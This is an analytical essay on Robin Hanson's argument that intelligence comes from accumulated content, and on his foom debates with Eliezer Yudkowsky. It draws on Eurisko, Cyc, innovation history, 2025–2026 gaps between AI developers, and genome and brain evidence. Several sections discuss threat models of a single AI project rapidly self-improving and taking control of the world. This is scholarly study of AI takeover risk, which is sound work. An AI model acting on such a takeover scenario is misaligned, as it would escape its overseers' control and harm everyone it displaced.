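# Robin Hanson's view that intelligence rests on accumulated content, not simple architecture

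## What Hanson claims and where the claim came from

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds that minds are capable because they contain many useful things, such as facts, routines, strategies and special-purpose tools. He doesn't think a handful of deep design insights separates a weak mind from a powerful one. He therefore predicts that no small AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and he describes those years as AI research.

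Hanson's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on making advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks a small team with a few key insights might well build a machine that far surpasses everyone else.

In their dispute, content means the knowledge, routines, strategies and special-purpose tools that a mind or program holds. Some of it comes as modules, which each do one narrow job and combine with others in real tasks. Architecture means the overall design of the mind or program, including its general method of learning. Both men use the nickname "foom" for one initially weak AI project outgrowing the rest of the world's combined abilities within days or weeks. Such growth would be local, meaning confined to a single project. Growth is global when many people copy and trade improvements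 and so advance more or less together.

### The debates of 2008 and 2011

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in dozens of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968 and set out to use its tools to build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because a few key insights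 are seldom enough, and tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong precedent and pointed instead to the arrival of human brains.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky guessed that a working theory of intelligence required about ten more insights, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, he said, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes from lots of people doing lots of specific things. Yudkowsky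 preferred to compare a mind to a car, which has a design and a function. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, when many more people were undecided.

### Eurisko and the lesson Lenat drew

Hanson got the idea that content is the bottleneck, and the word "content", from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whom both debaters admired. In the 1970s Lenat wrote AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical concepts. AM had a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try a looser version of it". It made small changes to pieces of code that represented concepts it already had. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it had opened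 up.

Lenat tried to fix this with Eurisko, a program that would look for heuristics the way AM had looked for mathematics. This was much harder than he had expected. AM's small changes to Lisp functions had often produced other meaningful functions, because Lisp, the programming language, fits mathematics closely. The same changes made to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, or worse. Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, so that a small change would usually produce another sensible heuristic. Eurisko used this language in eight domains, including number theory, chip design and the design of fleets for a war game called Traveller. Lenat entered one of its fleets in a Traveller tournament in 1981 and won. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40, because he had gone through its results every morning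 and thrown out bad heuristics.

Eurisko eventually stalled too. It had only a few rules for finding new rules, and they stopped producing anything good after a dozen or so uses. Lenat thought a hundred such rules, written by hand, might lead to a thousand heuristics and ten thousand discoveries before someone had to write more. He had also let Eurisko modify the code that decided what it worked on next, but he reported that this always caused bugs.

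Lenat thought people don't stall in this way because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of everyday knowledge, while programs learn slowly because they contain so little. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that content was the limiting factor for AI, and that tinkering with architecture, implementation and representation, which they abbreviated to "empty AIR", could achieve only so much. Hanson quoted the passage with approval.

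Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from Eurisko's failure, concluding that the program lacked insight, the abstract kind of knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. One stalled program is not enough evidence to decide between the two diagnoses. Eurisko's advantage over AM is also awkward for Lenat's side. Eurisko could find new heuristics, which AM could not, because Lenat had given it a better representation, and representation belongs to the "AIR" that he and Guha later played down. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

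### Cyc, or content by hand

Lenat acted on his lesson in 1984 by starting Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a logical language. The plan was for staff to enter knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to learn by reading and by talking with people. Once it reached the edge of human knowledge, it would run its own experiments. Lenat (1995) gave examples from about a million entries, including that nobody eats while asleep and that you can normally see a person's nose but not their heart. The project recorded such facts because encyclopedias leave them out.

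Hanson defended Lenat's Cyc project in "I Heart Cyc", a 2008 post that the debate book reprints. He found Lenat's theory reasonable and thought earlier researchers had been too comfortable starting every project from scratch when they should have pooled their work in one large knowledge base. He listed the usual complaints about Cyc, such as its logic-like format and its secrecy, but found none of its choices obviously and seriously wrong. He did not expect Cyc to produce human-level AI soon, but he wrote that serious AI projects ought to try to import its knowledge if knowing a lot mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed. He was firmer in the comments, where he said that AIs able to parse and use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. One reader replied that this could not be taken for granted.

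At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky cited Cyc as an iota of evidence against Hanson's view. Lenat had expected that a program with enough knowledge would take off, Yudkowsky said, and it "totally didn't". His description was fair, since the evidence was small but growing every year. Hanson answered that Cyc was impressive, that nobody had ever known how much knowledge was required, and that Cyc evidently didn't have enough yet. A few days later, in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he allowed that Lenat might also have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format. Either may be true, but if the failure of a content project can always be blamed on too little content or the wrong content, such failures barely test Hanson's theory.

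The take-off never came. In 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), and a company called Lucid began to sell the system. It did useful but narrow jobs, such as finding patients for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat died in 2023. Liu (2025), in the essay *Cyc*, estimated that the project had produced 30 million rules, cost 200 million dollars and taken 2,000 person-years, and found no evidence that it had led to general intelligence. Some specialists judge the work more kindly. Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, whose group used Cyc's representations for decades, told Marcus (2023), for *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, that it was the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could capture significant portions of common sense. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource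 for AI* (2025) still describes the project as continuing, but the wider field did not take up Cyc's knowledge in the way Hanson had expected. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm and suggests that its closed nature may be partly why.

Hanson forecast that machines able to read Cyc would arrive well before machines able to use human writing, and this forecast failed outright. By 2023 the public was using language models, which learn from enormous quantities of ordinary text, while Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, were still proposing ways to join such models to Cyc. They considered the models untrustworthy. They reported that ChatGPT first told them Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then said there was no way to know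 whether he dies during it. That criticism concerns how well the models used human writing, so it doesn't make Hanson's forecast any more accurate.

Hanson had assumed that machines would absorb tidy, explicit knowledge more easily than other kinds. He was wrong, and this matters for his wider argument because the approach that worked used a general learning method and did not require people to enter facts one at a time. Whether the resulting ability comes mostly from the method or from the content learned is a separate question.

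### The argument, step by step

*Debating Yudkowsky* describes the scenario that Hanson rejects. A research team finds a powerful insight into the architecture of general thinking and builds an AI around it. The AI then finds further insights faster than all the other teams combined, and restructures itself around each one. Eventually it learns so well that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world in a few weeks. The ordinary advantages of computers over brains, such as speed and editable code, do not support this scenario, since every competing team has them too.

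Hanson's case against it, put together from that post and from the 2011 debate, runs as follows.

1. "Intelligence" covers a vast range of mental tasks, and ability across that range comes from many separate pieces of content.
2. Architectural insights that would greatly raise ability across the whole range are rare, and probably few remain undiscovered.
3. A mind therefore becomes powerful by accumulating pieces, and one that starts with few of them accumulates slowly.
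4. Useful pieces turn up in many places. Projects that share, or merely leak, get the benefit of one another's finds, while a project working alone has only its own.
5. A team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty that it lacks, so its overall lead stays small.
6. So no one project can leap ahead of the world, and growth, however fast, will be mostly global.

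Hanson based the second step partly on the record of innovation, in which most value comes from many small advances, and partly on evidence from AI itself. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. He added that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.

Yudkowsky's best reply is to the third step of Hanson's argument. He said Hanson must show both that a mind needs content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content", meaning no single general method that would let a system produce or absorb content very fast. His candidates for such a method were learning itself, in some workable approximation to ideal probabilistic reasoning, and the scientific method, which people worked out once and then applied in many fields. A machine with such a method could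 take in what it needed from the internet, so its initial ignorance would hardly matter.

He also complained that Hanson switched between two positions: that no such leap in ability is possible, and that the leap will happen but in many places at once. The complaint is partly fair. The first three steps are about whether the leap is possible and the next two are about who makes it, and a person could accept either half without the other. Lenat came close to doing so, since he believed in content as firmly as anyone but expected it to produce a take-off inside his own project. Hanson therefore also needs the claim that content spreads, because the claim that content matters most does not rule out foom by itself.

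Hanson accepts that superintelligent machines will exist and that the world economy may come to grow much faster because of them. Asked in 2011 whether a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the present world, he said he had no doubt that it could. He said the basement scenario had a small chance of happening and was worth somebody's work. He takes one local scenario more seriously, whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. An emulation does nothing useful until it is fully right, at which point it works as well as the person. If computing were cheap when a team first succeeded, that team could run a great many fast copies at once. Hanson thought this timing relatively unlikely. The exception is consistent with his theory, since an emulation already contains a human being's content.

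### What counts as content

The definitions don't clearly separate architecture from content when a mind has many small parts, a weakness Hanson himself revealed in the 2011 debate. He granted that a head like Yudkowsky's could hold much more and be vastly more powerful for it. He said he would call most of the addition content, even if Yudkowsky preferred to call it architecture, because once there are "a million little pieces, architecture is kind of—content."

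On that reading, a design improvement counts as architecture only if it is large and one of a few. This makes the claim nearly true by definition, because almost any source of ability can be divided into enough pieces to count as content. The claim can still be tested, though, because Hanson went on to ask whether one or two things alone would make a mind vastly more powerful. If so, he is wrong, whether those things are called architecture or content.

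It also helps to separate three things that the word has covered, because the evidence bears on each differently.

Cyc was made of hand-entered content, which people pay for item by item. On Liu's totals, each person-year produced about 15,000 rules, at nearly seven dollars a rule. If general ability had to be built this way, no basement team could afford it and foom would be impossible. Cyc is the main test of this approach, and forty years of work on it did not lead to general ability.

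Learned content is what a system acquires from data or experience. A short learning method designed by people can acquire an immense amount of it, so both sides can cite the same machine as evidence. Hanson can point to how much the machine has learned, and Yudkowsky to how compact its learning method is. Language models are an example, and what they imply for the debate depends on how general the method is, how fast it works and how many projects have it.

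The million little pieces are small improvements to the design itself. The record of innovation is the most direct evidence about them, and the short human genome limits how many the brain's inborn design can contain. They favour global growth as long as they leak from one project to another. If a project's AI could find them quickly and in private, that project would be accumulating locally what Hanson says matters.

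## How innovation in economies and software bears on the claim

### The record of innovation

Hanson rests his case partly on the economic record of innovation. He argues that improvements that help across a wide range of uses are rarer than narrow ones, and that they usually need many small improvements around them before they work well. Intelligence has the widest range of uses, so he expects discoveries that improve all of it at once to be very rare.

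In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the AI research group AI Impacts, Hanson said that the speed or energy efficiency of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800 follows a fairly smooth curve, and that the biggest jumps make up a small part of the whole rise. He thinks the value of tools is similarly spread out, with most of it in a great many specific tools and little in the most general ones, in both industry and education. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will bring small gains, because the typical tool accounts for little of the total value.

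He also pointed out that the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all academic citations, and that this pattern is the same in every field. He allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't measure. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because if mathematics has the same pattern as every other subject, the pattern may have more to do with how academics cite than with the size of their discoveries.

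The locomotive example also leaves out the step from having no locomotives to having one, because the curve starts when there are already locomotives to measure. In his 2011 debate with Hanson at Jane Street, Yudkowsky said he also expected small, steady gains from a superintelligence, but only after some very large insights had got it started. Hanson gave no figures from the innovation literature in that debate or in the 2019 interview, so his summary doesn't establish how much the rare large steps contribute. His summary is still a reasonable default for a technology that nobody has shown to be unusual.

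Hanson recognises three great exceptions: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. In each case, he said, the world's growth rate rose a hundredfold or more within a short time. He thinks all three worked mainly by helping innovations to spread. In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's investigation of AI risk, he credited the Industrial Revolution mainly to new ways for experts to communicate, such as scientific societies, and not to the steam engine.

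The first movers' advantage also shrank each time. Early humans displaced their rivals, who could neither copy them nor trade with them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained more from industry than other regions did, but it still had to trade with them, and its inventions spread. Three events are very few to draw a trend from, and Hanson calls them a useful but weak guide.

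### A city or a car

Hanson had already compared a mind to a city a year before the Jane Street debate, in a mock-serious blog post reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky. In it, he imagined planners looking for a theory of the super-city, hoping that each improvement to their city would make the next one more valuable, until they had earned enough trillions to build a war machine and enslave everybody else. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because a city works well when people get many details right. He added that a city's parts depend on one another so closely that nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. He thought the same was true of minds.

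In 2014 Hanson added an analogy about someone in the year 1000 who knows that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and uses it to make everyone bow to him. But industry is spread across thousands of places, and it took thousands of inventions and thousands of people to make it work. Hanson thinks it is the same mistake to expect a lone project to invent superintelligence.

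Hanson thought intelligence was more like "betterness", a name for a vast range of things that people care about. New York's betterness, for example, isn't in any one place. Yudkowsky preferred the comparison with a car, and said that people could just as well talk about a car's mysterious "forwardness". He thought intelligence was a single technology, and that one team often gets far ahead of the others in a single technology. Hanson agreed that teams get far ahead on narrow things, but objected that intelligence isn't narrow.

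These comparisons don't settle anything, since Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose one that already had the structure he believed in. A stronger engine makes a car faster on almost any road, while no single part of New York does as much for the rest of the city. The comparisons do suggest looking for a part of the mind that works like an engine. If there is one, Yudkowsky's picture is the better one.

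Yudkowsky later complained that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps returning to its own favourite analogy. He said that Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied in 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He argued that concepts which a large community of researchers has tested on many cases deserve more trust than newly invented ones, and that the study of economic growth comes closest to the broad growth in ability that foom would involve. He granted that an AI able to redesign itself would be something new. But he wrote that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had jumped only three times, so one more factor probably wouldn't make it jump again.

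That rule is sensible when the new factor resembles the old ones. But economists built their models by studying economies in which humans did the research, so the models are least reliable on the point Yudkowsky raises.

### The module argument of 2014

Hanson makes the argument most fully in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 Overcoming Bias post replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines one project building a machine that at first improves because people work on it. After a "crossover", it improves mainly through its own efforts, and eventually it matches the intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom thought this would more likely take minutes to years than decades, and that the first project to get there would probably end up controlling the world. By comparison, the world economy in 2014 was doubling about every fifteen years.

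Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. In his view, human brains are good at these tasks because evolution has filled them with well-honed modules, and most tasks use many modules at once. He uses this to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky had taken as a sign that intelligence is one thing. Performance on tasks that share modules will tend to be correlated, even if the quality of each module varies independently.

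Computers also work by combining software modules from libraries that programmers have built up over decades. Improving software is itself a mental task, which consists of making modules better, adding new ones and finding new combinations. The work is slow because software tends to break when its context changes, so programmers spend much of their time writing modules that closely resemble old ones. More abstract designs would avoid this, but they are hard to find.

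Hanson argues that a system probably needs thousands of good modules to perform well over a wide range of tasks, and that it needs them to innovate well over that range too. A much better innovator would need much better versions of all those modules. He thinks building them would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

Hanson asks Bostrom what would let one small project innovate so much faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as well as it can. Better software helps people write better software, but this happens outside the project as well as inside it. Secrecy would stop others from building on the project's work, but it would also cost the project the revenue from selling that work. The project could specialise in the theory of innovation, but Hanson doubts there is much useful theory to find.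 He thinks it would instead have to get better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

When many modules share a task equally, speeding up one of them barely speeds up the whole. The following illustration is not Hanson's own. Suppose a task takes an hour, split equally among N modules. If one module becomes instantaneous, the task takes (N − 1)/N of an hour, so it runs N/(N − 1) times as fast. That factor is 1.11 for ten modules and 1.001 for a thousand. Doubling the speed of the thousand-module task would require making five hundred modules instantaneous.

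The result no longer holds if an improvement reaches all the modules at once. A chip that runs twice as fast halves the time of the whole task, however many modules there are. Hanson accepts that such broad improvements exist, given how much he credits to cheaper hardware. But they give a lone project little advantage, because its rivals can buy the same chips.

A better general method of learning, which Yudkowsky calls a "master trick", would be a bigger problem for Hanson's view, since a project could keep it from others. The Open Philanthropy staff who spoke to Hanson in 2016 thought such a method was more plausible than an insight that directly improved performance everywhere. The finished system could still be as complicated as Hanson expects, so finding many modules in it wouldn't refute the staff's view.

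A further difficulty is that even if a mind has a thousand parts, a small lead could become a large one late in the process, unless the team behind can quickly copy the modules it lacks. If k of the N modules are instantaneous, the task goes faster by a factor of N/(N − k). If two teams are working on a thousand modules and have made 500 and 505 of them instantaneous, they work at 2 and 2.02 times the original speed. When they reach 990 and 995, they work at 100 and 200 times the original speed, so the leader is twice as fast although it is still only five modules ahead.

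### From many pieces to small leads

The number of pieces also affects how large a lead a team is likely to gain. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that two equally good teams are looking for a thousand equally useful pieces, and each piece is equally likely to go to either team. About 95% of the time, each team will find between 470 and 530 pieces. If there is only one piece to find, one team gets everything. Trade and leaks then shrink whatever lead a team gains.

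This assumes that finding one piece doesn't make a team any better at finding the next. In 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the rest, including unequal resources, earlier wins that help a firm win again, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said he focused mostly on recursivity and cumulative advantage. The two men mainly disagree about how strong each factor will be.

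Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about leaks of innovations. Yudkowsky said that organisations can keep secrets if they are willing to pay for it, as the US National Security Agency does. He could think of no industry in which a group of firms traded innovations among themselves and kept them from everyone else. He added that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private. Hanson asked why, if secrecy is so affordable, firms don't keep more secrets. He answered that they gain from leaks. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take its ideas with them, and accepts this because other companies' ideas will reach it in the same way.

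One audience member objected that a single key idea is easier to leak than a vast database of knowledge that is "all kind of linked together in a useful way". Hanson replied that the speed of any one leak mattered less than the number of separate advantages on each side. It's still a good objection, because Hanson himself says the value lies in a large body of content, and an employee can't carry that out in their head.

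Yudkowsky also recalled a McKinsey study, which Hanson had posted on his blog a few days before, showing that productivity varied between factories by a factor of five and that the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. The study partly supports Hanson, since it shows that a firm can be much better than its rivals without quickly taking over the market. But if know-how spread as easily as he suggests, the factories should not have differed so much.

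The dispute is about how local growth will be, not how fast, so none of this implies that progress will be slow. But Hanson agreed that, all else equal, a faster jump by one project makes a local takeover more likely. He also said that speed has to be compared with what is happening elsewhere. For example, a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month.

### Why brain emulation is different

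Hanson makes an exception for whole-brain emulation because an emulation is nearly useless until it works. He compared this to a radio signal from aliens, which is only noise until somebody decodes it, but then provides many technical secrets at once.

How much this would favour one team depends on which technology is ready last. If it is scanning, Hanson expects a big consortium to pay for the final scan as soon as it is cheap enough. If it is computing, the first emulations will be too expensive to run in large numbers. It would be more disruptive if brain-cell modelling came last, because nobody can predict when researchers will succeed, and computers may already be cheap by then. Even then, emulations that ran twenty times faster than people would give a team no advantage over rivals who could run theirs just as cheaply.

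Yudkowsky thought that other kinds of AI would have a threshold too. He said that dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly doesn't get you 90 per cent of Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expected the first AI that really worked to be far more useful than the prototype just before it. Hanson's argument for small leads therefore depends both on the amount of content in a mind and on half-finished systems being useful, so that teams can sell them, copy them and learn from them.

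### Leads between AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Hanson's view implies that the leading AI developers should stay fairly close together, and so far they have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The order also changes. In February, according to Epoch AI, Google was narrowly ahead with 156.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both within a point and a half of it. Differences this small are within the index's margin of error. By 11 November, Anthropic had moved ahead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

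A harder test is the gap between these companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The usual measure is how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several results from Epoch's own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the gap for cybersecurity alone.

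| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
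| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may lag somewhat further behind than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A model can do better on public questions if it has seen them in training. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout, and calls it remarkable that laboratories with far smaller budgets have kept it so stable.

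This is good evidence for Hanson's view about leads. Developers with less money have repeatedly matched the leaders within about a year, and often much sooner. Open-weight models also partly address the worry about leaking a vast database, because anyone who downloads one gets everything it has learned. But the figures don't show that ability comes from many separate pieces, because developers would also stay close together if they all used the same powerful learning method and had enough computing power to run it. The figures also don't include everything the leaders have, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

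The figures are least informative about a future system that does its own research. Foom would take days or weeks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a project with a similar lead built a system that could improve itself that quickly, the process would be over before its rivals had built one. A three-month lead is small only if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, which Yudkowsky denies.

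In October 2026, leading models could not yet do all the work of a research group. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch tested six leading models on eleven tasks from its own work, and no model reliably met its standards. The models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the leaders should begin to pull away as AI systems take over more of this work. Measurements so far show no clear sign of that. Epoch's average lag for general ability rose from about three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months through most of 2025.

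## What the short genome, the brain and the chimpanzee show

### Yudkowsky's genome argument

If a mind has a part that works like a car's engine, the human brain is the obvious place to look for it. At Jane Street in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a human being are short. DNA encodes these instructions in four chemical letters, which come in matched pairs called base pairs. Yudkowsky went through the argument quickly, so here is the version he and Hanson published, with the arithmetic filled in.

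1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Specifying one of four letters takes 2 bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.
2. At least 90 per cent of it is junk that does nothing for the body. That leaves at most 75 megabytes.
3. Those 75 megabytes include some 30,000 genes and have to describe the whole body, so the brain's share is smaller still.
4. The brain is therefore not very complicated next to a program such as Windows Vista, although it uses its complexity far better.
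5. So people probably don't need a thousand deep mathematical insights before they can build a mind.

Yudkowsky arrived at his guess of about ten more insights by looking through Pearl's work and an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much was still missing. He didn't derive it from the genome, and he admitted that it was one of his more intuitive claims.

The sizes have held up well. In *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the science writer Dynomight starts from 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2 billion bits (775 megabytes), and then explains why this simple count needs correcting. People carry two versions of each base pair, but the two are nearly always the same, so the second adds little. Geneticists now count about 20,000 protein-coding genes, a third fewer than Yudkowsky said.

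The share of useful DNA is harder to estimate. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved roughly 5 to 11 per cent of the human genome. These comparisons miss some working DNA that varies freely between species. But some positions work equally well with more than one letter, so they hold less than 2 bits. A tenth is still a reasonable estimate, and Yudkowsky's argument would still hold if the true figure were twice that.

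### What a short description leaves open

The last step is weak, because a short description can still be very complicated. At 40 bytes a line, 75 megabytes is nearly 1.9 million lines of code. If the brain contained a thousand insights, each could have 75 kilobytes, or about 1,900 lines, which is plenty for a deep idea. The same space could also hold ten insights and a lot of routine detail. The number of insights in the brain therefore can't be inferred from the genome's size.

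Hanson made a similar point in March 2016 on Extropy-Chat, a mailing list about future technology. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, quotes him as writing, "You can code an awful lot of complexity into even 100MB of code." Hanson added that such code could take a very long time to understand if it was tangled and nobody had the original, documented version.

Other critics have objected that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it and a womb to grow in. This is true, but the genome also contains the instructions for building cells and wombs, so they add little design beyond what the genome already holds. Growth can't create design from nothing either. If a useful structure depends on a hundred independent yes-or-no choices, something has to supply about a hundred bits to settle them.

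Experience adds much more. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each stored one byte, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, more than a million times as much as the useful part of the genome. Most of that content must therefore come from learning or chance. The short genome limits only the inborn design, and a person with a simple inborn design could still depend on an enormous amount of learned content.

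Hanson didn't dispute Yudkowsky's figures in the debate. He said the question was what makes the brain powerful. When Yudkowsky pointed at his head and spoke of "this algorithm", Hanson replied that there were "million of algorithms in there", and that laptops were slowly acquiring more of them. He gave no evidence for the number. If he meant a million inborn algorithms, each would have to fit into 75 bytes, about two lines of code. His remark is much more plausible as a description of everything an adult has learned.

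### The complicated 1 per cent

Hanson's 2016 blog post *How Good 99% Brains?* gave a better reason for expecting complexity. He pointed out that part of a software system can be measured by its lines of code or by the memory and processing it uses. Lines of code roughly track how hard the part is to create and understand. The volume of a brain region is more like a measure of the resources it uses, since activity levels are similar throughout the brain.

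The two measures can differ enormously. Removing the parts of a program that use the fewest resources, until resource use has fallen by 1 per cent, could delete a great many lines of code and severely limit what the program can do. Hanson suggested that the quarter of the brain that is easiest to understand might therefore account for 1 per cent or less of its code. Researchers could understand 99 per cent of the brain's volume and still be a long way from building anything as useful as a whole brain. He concluded that brain emulation would probably come before human-level AI written from scratch.

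The post shows that finding a large, simple region of the brain wouldn't be enough to refute Hanson, though its figures are hypothetical and it doesn't mention genes.

Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years trying and failing to find genes that wire up part of the brain, accepted these premises but rejected the conclusion. He thought the brainstem and nearby structures were the complicated parts, because evolution has wired them in detail. The cortex, the folded outer layer, is much larger but needs fewer genetic instructions, because it gets most of its complexity by learning. He wrote that the complicated parts "are not important for being smart". They handle things like moving the gut, which an AI doesn't need to do.

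Hanson asked him what evidence there was that a good model of the cortex would be enough to do most jobs. Smigrodzki gave five kinds:

- Damage to parts of the cortex removes particular higher abilities, such as arithmetic or recognising objects, while small injuries to the brainstem can take away movement or sensation and leave these abilities intact.
- Brain activity during thinking is mostly in the cortex.
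- Primates differ much more in their cortex than in their brainstem.
- The genetic differences between humans and other primates affect the development of the cortex more than that of the brainstem.
- Robots could already walk and handle objects using narrow programs, while higher abilities were coming from large networks that learn.

He admitted that extensive damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, causes broad mental problems in adults, and that the genetic work was unfinished. His list is good evidence that the cortex does most of the thinking, but weaker evidence that the cortex would learn to think without the rest of the brain, because older structures supply drives and rewards that influence what a person learns.

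Hanson and Smigrodzki argued about it again that June, in a discussion of Hanson's book on brain emulation. Smigrodzki said that brains organise themselves from a small number of principles. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, answered that nobody knew this, and that the principles might not work without masses of other detail. He asked Smigrodzki to imagine dozens of old statistics programs that survive only as machine code, without the source code. Like brains, these programs learn from data, but it would still be very hard to extract a general version from them.

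Hanson's example shows why copying a brain is hard, but someone who wants a statistics program can write a new one without decoding the old ones. Smigrodzki thought AI researchers had this advantage. Altering a mouse's genes and seeing the result takes six months to two years, while a programmer can change code and see the first results in five minutes. AI has since advanced a great deal without anyone decoding the brainstem, which fits Smigrodzki's view better than Hanson's.

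Hanson's later post, *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, is awkward for his 2014 argument about modules. He wrote that evolution couldn't keep adding new code, as programmers do, because brain tissue takes up space and energy, so it had to keep searching for more compact and abstract ways to represent what was already there. He thinks the result is better organised than ordinary software but less modular. He still insisted that the whole system isn't simple, even if some parts seem to be. But if the brain's breadth comes from how well evolution organised it, architecture explains much of that breadth.

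### One general method in the cortex?

The idea that the cortex uses much the same method everywhere goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes the idea furthest. It hypothesizes that people learn all their significant mental algorithms and are born with only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits.

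The cortex has specialised areas. Damage to Broca's area, for example, makes it hard to produce speech, while people with damage to Wernicke's area often speak fluent nonsense. These areas are in much the same places in most people, so there must be some inborn structure. But specialisation doesn't require a different method in each area, because areas that receive different inputs will learn different things. When the damage happens in childhood, other areas often take over the lost functions, which would be surprising if each area could do only one job.

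Research on cell types supports the division that Smigrodzki drew. In a 2023 atlas of the adult human brain, scientists sorted the cells into more than 3,000 groups and found that neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain were especially varied. This suggests that much of the inborn detail is outside the cortex. The atlas doesn't show that the cortex is simple, because the number of cell types doesn't measure the number of ideas, and cells of the same type can connect in many ways.

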